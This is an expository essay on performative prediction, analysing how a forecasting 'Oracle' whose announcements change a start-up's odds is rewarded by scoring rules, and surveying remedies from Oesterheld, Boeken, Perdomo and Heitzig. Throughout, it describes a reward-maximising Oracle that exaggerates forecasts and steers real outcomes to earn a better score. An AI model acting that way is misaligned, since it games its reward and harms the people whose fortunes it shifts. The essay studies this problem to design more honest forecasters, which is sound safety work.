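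The lead-and-shift test is too crude to identify the safe cases. In the example with multiples of ten, the question fails the test even though 40% remains the top answer, because the lead is only 0.006 while the scores of the most extreme answers change by 0.02. For a numerical answer, it is better for Alice to check directly whether the influence could move the chance past the nearest boundary.

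### Three forecasts that come true

Heitzig describes a start-up whose founder and investors react much more strongly. If the Oracle refuses to answer, the company has a 40% chance of success. If the Oracle announces a chance p, the actual chance becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36) × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

The formula makes g(p) equal p at exactly three points, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, where one of the brackets is zero. Each of those forecasts is accurate if the Oracle announces it. The last bracket helps keep the actual chance of success between 5% and 95%.

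Heitzig doesn't score the possible forecasts, but they are easy to score. If the actual chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected squared-error score of −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p².

| The Oracle announces | Actual chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The top answer in the silent world is 0.4. A reward-maximising Oracle won't give it, because announcing 0.4 lowers the chance to 0.31 and earns only −0.22. Nor will it give any of the three forecasts that come true. It earns most by saying 0 or 1, which exaggerates the forecast and makes the outcome easier to predict. Saying 0 instead of 0.1 also halves the company's chance of survival.

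The tie between 0 and 1 is a worse problem than the exaggeration. The Oracle scores equally well with either answer, but its choice determines whether the company has a 5% or a 95% chance of success.

Alice could remove 0 and 1 from a list of possible answers spaced a tenth apart. The best remaining answers are 0.1 and 0.9, so the Oracle's answer is now honest. But these two also tie, so the Oracle still decides what happens to the company.

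A different proper scoring rule can break the tie, but then the choice of rule determines which forecast the Oracle gives. Under the logarithmic score, an answer of 0% or 100% risks an unlimited penalty. The best optimistic forecast is about 97.5%, with an expected score of −0.23, and the best pessimistic one is about 2%, with an expected score of −0.26. The Oracle therefore answers 97.5%, and the company succeeds 94% of the time. Alice may have chosen the logarithmic score for technical reasons, without meaning to favour this founder.

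The bias can also go the other way. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if the newspaper published them. But with their formula for readers' reactions and a squared-error score, the AI scores best by forecasting that a run is certain, and a run then happens about 95% of the time.

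### Why exaggeration pays

The scores for the profit forecasts came from a curve that bends upward. Call that curve G. An Oracle that announces p for the start-up now expects a reward of

G(p) + (g(p) − p) × G′(p)

where G′ is the slope of the curve. At the best forecast, a small change in p must leave the reward unchanged, unless that forecast is 0 or 1. Working this out gives

p − g(p) = g′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

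The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, g′(p) measures how strongly the actual chance responds to a small change in the forecast, and G″ measures how sharply the scoring curve bends. The error is zero only if g′(p) is zero or the scoring curve is flat at p.

For the squared-error score, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½, so the error equals the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the biased coin example discussed earlier, the best forecast was about 33 points above 50% and the response was 0.2, so the error was about 6.7 points.

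Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule, there is a gentle reaction whose only self-consistent forecast is not the highest-scoring one. They also show that if the reaction is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, a highest-scoring forecast between the extremes almost never exactly matches the resulting probability. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast.

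Scoring rules that are normally interchangeable can also favor different answers when the Oracle influences the outcome. The curve G(p) = p² gives the squared-error score plus one point if the company succeeds. That extra point doesn't affect the Oracle's best answer when the Oracle can't affect success. Here it breaks the tie between 0 and 1 in favor of 1, because the company succeeds 95% of the time if the Oracle says 1 and only 5% of the time if it says 0.

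### Two outcomes and more than two

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential curves to keep the highest-scoring forecast close to the truth. If G(p) = e^(Kp), then G′(p)/G″(p) = 1/K for every p, so the error is the response divided by K. With K = 100 and a response of at most 1, the highest-scoring forecast is within one percentage point of the truth.

The drawback is that the penalties are very uneven. With K = 100, the Oracle's penalty for a small misstatement is about 17 million times as large near 67% as near 50%. An AI system trained on such scores might learn to be careful near 67% and careless near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with comparable accuracy has penalties that vary this extremely.

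The exponential rule also doesn't stop the Oracle from steering events. In the start-up example, the Oracle would forecast about 92%, accurate to within a point, because an honest high forecast earns far more than an honest low one. Alice could use a curve that falls as p rises, but then the Oracle would choose the forecast near 10%.

If there are three or more possible outcomes, such as failing, being bought or listing on the stock market, Alice cannot get even this degree of honesty. When the Oracle's influence is weak, the error she has to accept grows at least in proportion to that influence. A yes-or-no question is therefore easier to score well, though its answer gives the founder less information.

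Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the reward for making outcomes easy to predict. They score an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the chances that it produces. For a yes-or-no outcome, Alice can get such an estimate from two similar start-ups that receive the same forecast p. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the two results are independent, then the score

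−(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

has an average of −(p − g(p))². The highest possible average is zero, and only a forecast that comes true earns it.

This works for any reaction that allows a self-consistent forecast, but it needs two companies because one company has only one outcome. It also gives the Oracle more choice than before. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% all earn exactly zero, so the Oracle can pick any of them.

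### Learning from outcomes without seeking influence

A forecaster can treat past outcomes as fixed and fit its next forecast to them, instead of choosing the forecast that will earn the most. In a long series of start-ups just like this one, it might announce 40% to the first group, find that 31% succeed, and announce 31% to the next group. It then finds that 23% succeed, then 17%, then 14%, and its forecasts settle at 10%. If it starts above 80%, they settle at 90% instead. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could be safer because the final forecast depends on where the process started, not on any goal.

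In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory of performative prediction and proved that this kind of repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor when the penalty for error is smooth and curved enough and people react weakly enough to the predictions. For a single forecast with a squared-error penalty, the actual chance must always move by less than the forecast does. The start-up violates this condition because, near 80%, each extra point in the forecast raises the chance by about 1.17 points. Forecasts on either side of 80% therefore move away from it.

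Later work shows that this condition matters. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which failure is certain if the forecast chance of success is above 50%, and success is certain otherwise. No forecast comes true, and with repeated retraining the forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever. They also cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that when reactions are strong but smooth, a stable predictor may exist, but finding one is "PPAD-hard". This means it is as hard as a large class of problems that have solutions but no known fast way to find them.

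Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the forecaster choose at random among several predictors. A learning method has "no regret" if its average penalty exceeds that of the best single predictor in hindsight by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero. A random choice among the predictors that any such method produces is approximately stable, however people react.

In the threshold example, the forecaster could announce 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. Companies given the 50% forecast succeed and those given 50.1% fail, so half succeed overall. No single fixed forecast would have fitted those results noticeably better. But every founder has received a forecast that is wrong by about 50 points, so this kind of stability is of little use to them.

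A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that 30% of its 30% forecasts come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster can always efficiently learn to be calibrated, even if people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast, but that the resulting forecasts can be as uninformative as possible. For example, suppose a forecast of 0% guarantees that a start-up fails, 100% guarantees that it succeeds, and 50% gives it a 50% chance. All three forecasts are calibrated, but the 50% forecast gives no information about which companies will succeed and has the worst squared-error score.

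It is also more practical to look for a stable predictor than for the one with the highest score. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a forecaster can check that a predictor is stable using only the data that follow its deployment, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what would have followed every alternative. Finding a stable predictor still takes repeated public forecasts, each of which affects real companies. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) is about keeping the number of these forecasts small.

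### Forecasts that depend on the funding

Alice can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for two probabilities of success, one if the company raises $2 million and one if it doesn't. Suppose the forecast affects the company only by helping to determine whether it raises the money. The Oracle might answer 55% with the money and 15% without it. Announcing these figures may change whether the company gets the money, but it doesn't change either probability.

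Boeken and colleagues call such a target "forecast-invariant" and illustrate it with an epidemic. If officials impose distancing whenever a forecast of many cases seems likely to come true, that forecast will turn out wrong. A forecaster can still correctly predict that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which quantities affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. If a pessimistic forecast also makes the founder's best engineer resign, Alice has to add whether the engineer stays to the conditions.

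The correct pair of figures exists, but an ordinary scoring rule may not reward the Oracle for giving it. The outcome is easier to predict for a company with a 15% chance of success than for one with a 55% chance, so the Oracle can gain by discouraging investors from funding the company. Decision markets have the same problem, and the remedy used there also works here if the investors sometimes fund companies at random.

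The founder may still want to know how likely her company is to succeed, all things considered, including the Oracle's influence.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Every method that gives her a single figure still requires a choice between 10% and 90%. Heitzig proposes that the Oracle instead report a set of figures, using a rule that is fixed in advance and leaves the Oracle nothing to decide.

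Let C be a set of possible chances, and let f(C) be the company's chance of success after the Oracle announces C. Announcing a set with one member p is the same as announcing p, so f({p}) = g(p). Announcing the empty set ∅ means refusing to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline of 0.4.

Requiring only that f(C) be one of the figures in C is too weak a condition. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} could both meet it, so the Oracle would still have to choose between them. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information. The condition also doesn't account for how readers respond to a set. An investor who hears "10% or 90%" may decide to believe 90% and invest accordingly.

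Heitzig therefore takes every narrower reading into account. Define

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

F maps a set C to the set of all chances of success that would follow from the sets C′ a reader could get by narrowing C down. The Oracle's answer must satisfy F(C) = C, so every reading of the answer leads to a chance that the answer includes, and every chance in the answer follows from some reading of it.

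Several sets can satisfy this equation, but one of them is contained in all the others. This is because a larger set has more subsets, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any operator with this property has a least fixed point. A short proof follows.

Let M be the set of figures that belong to every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. At least one such C exists, the whole range from 0 to 1. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. This holds for every such C, so F(M) lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is itself one of the sets C. M therefore lies inside F(M), and the two are equal. Any other solution is also one of the sets C, so it contains M.

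Unlike the 1954 proofs about public forecasts, this argument doesn't require reactions to be continuous. The answer also can't be empty, because ∅ is a subset of every set, so every solution contains the baseline.

The Oracle can build the answer in steps, starting with ∅, which gives F(∅) = {0.4}. It then takes each subset of {0.4}: announcing ∅ leads to 0.4, and announcing {0.4} leads to 0.31. The next step adds 0.23, from announcing 0.31 alone, and 0.27, from announcing 0.31 and 0.4 together. Heitzig assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the chance towards 0.4, more strongly the wider the announced range is. The figures keep falling towards 0.1 without reaching it, so he adds such limits to the set. On a fine grid, the result is everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

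### The interval from baseline to equilibrium

An answer with gaps is awkward to use, so Heitzig also considers a version in which the Oracle may report only intervals. He proves that, under three conditions, the least solution is the interval from the baseline to the figure reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast. The response g must be continuous, it must never fall as the forecast rises, and announcing a range must never lead to a chance outside those that its individual figures would produce. For the start-up, the interval is 10% to 40%.

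The start-up example doesn't quite meet the theorem's third condition. Announcing 94% alone gives a 92.75% chance of success, but announcing "94% to 96%" gives 92.66%, because the founder dislikes ambiguity. The interval is still 10% to 40%. Every range inside it leads to a weighted average of two figures between 10% and 40%, so no reading leads outside it, and any smaller interval would leave out the baseline or one of the repeated corrections. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

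If the Oracle has no influence, f(C) is the same figure for every C, including ∅. F(C) then contains only that figure, so the answer reduces to a single number.

The width of the interval is therefore a rough guide to how far a question is from being answer-independent. For the start-up whose chance rises from 42% to 44% when the Oracle gives any figure, that range is the interval. Both ends round to 40%, which confirms that the answer to the nearest tenth stays the same when the Oracle gives it. The interval for Heitzig's start-up is 30 percentage points wide, too wide for any single answer to the nearest tenth to cover.

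A wide interval proves that the Oracle has influence, but a narrow one doesn't prove that it has none. If the baseline had been 10% instead of 40%, the answer would be just 10%, because announcing 10% leaves the chance at 10%. Yet announcing 90% would still raise it to 90%.

### What the set depends on

A small difference in the baseline can greatly change the answer. With a baseline of 79%, repeated corrections lead down to 10%, and the Oracle reports "10% to 79%". With a baseline of 81%, they lead up to 90%, and it reports "81% to 90%". The baseline depends on how people interpret a refusal to answer; for example, investors who expected a forecast may take silence as bad news.

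Heitzig offers a second rule, which answers with a range that includes the baseline and every single-number forecast that comes true. For the start-up, the range is 10% to 90%. This treats the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts alike, but an investor who needs at least a 50% chance learns almost nothing from it.

The choice between these rules affects the company as well as the investor. By Heitzig's formula, announcing "10% to 40%" gives the company about a 22% chance of success, and announcing "10% to 90%" gives it about 41%. Whoever picks the rule therefore nearly doubles or halves the company's chance, even though the Oracle has no choice under either rule. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

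The hardest practical problem is learning f. To find the set, the Oracle needs to know what would follow every announcement it might make, but each company provides data only on the announcement it actually received. Heitzig suggests training a network to estimate the chance of success after any hypothetical report, and having separate software search for the least solution. Training would reward the network only for accuracy, so it could be a predictor trained with no signal from the consequences of its answers, such as the one Bengio and colleagues propose. But nobody can check the network's estimates for reports that the Oracle never makes, so a badly trained network could still steer the answer through those estimates.

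Even a small unintentional error can greatly change the reported answer. For forecasts between 80% and 90%, the start-up's actual chance of success exceeds the forecast by less than half a percentage point. If a network underestimates the chance in this range by half a point, no optimistic forecast will appear to come true. For a company with a baseline of 85%, the reported interval would then change from "85% to 90%" to "10% to 85%".

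Alice could measure the reactions by announcing forecasts at random to many similar companies. With reactions like these, 90 of every 100 companies told they had a 10% chance of success would fail, compared with 60 if the Oracle had said nothing.
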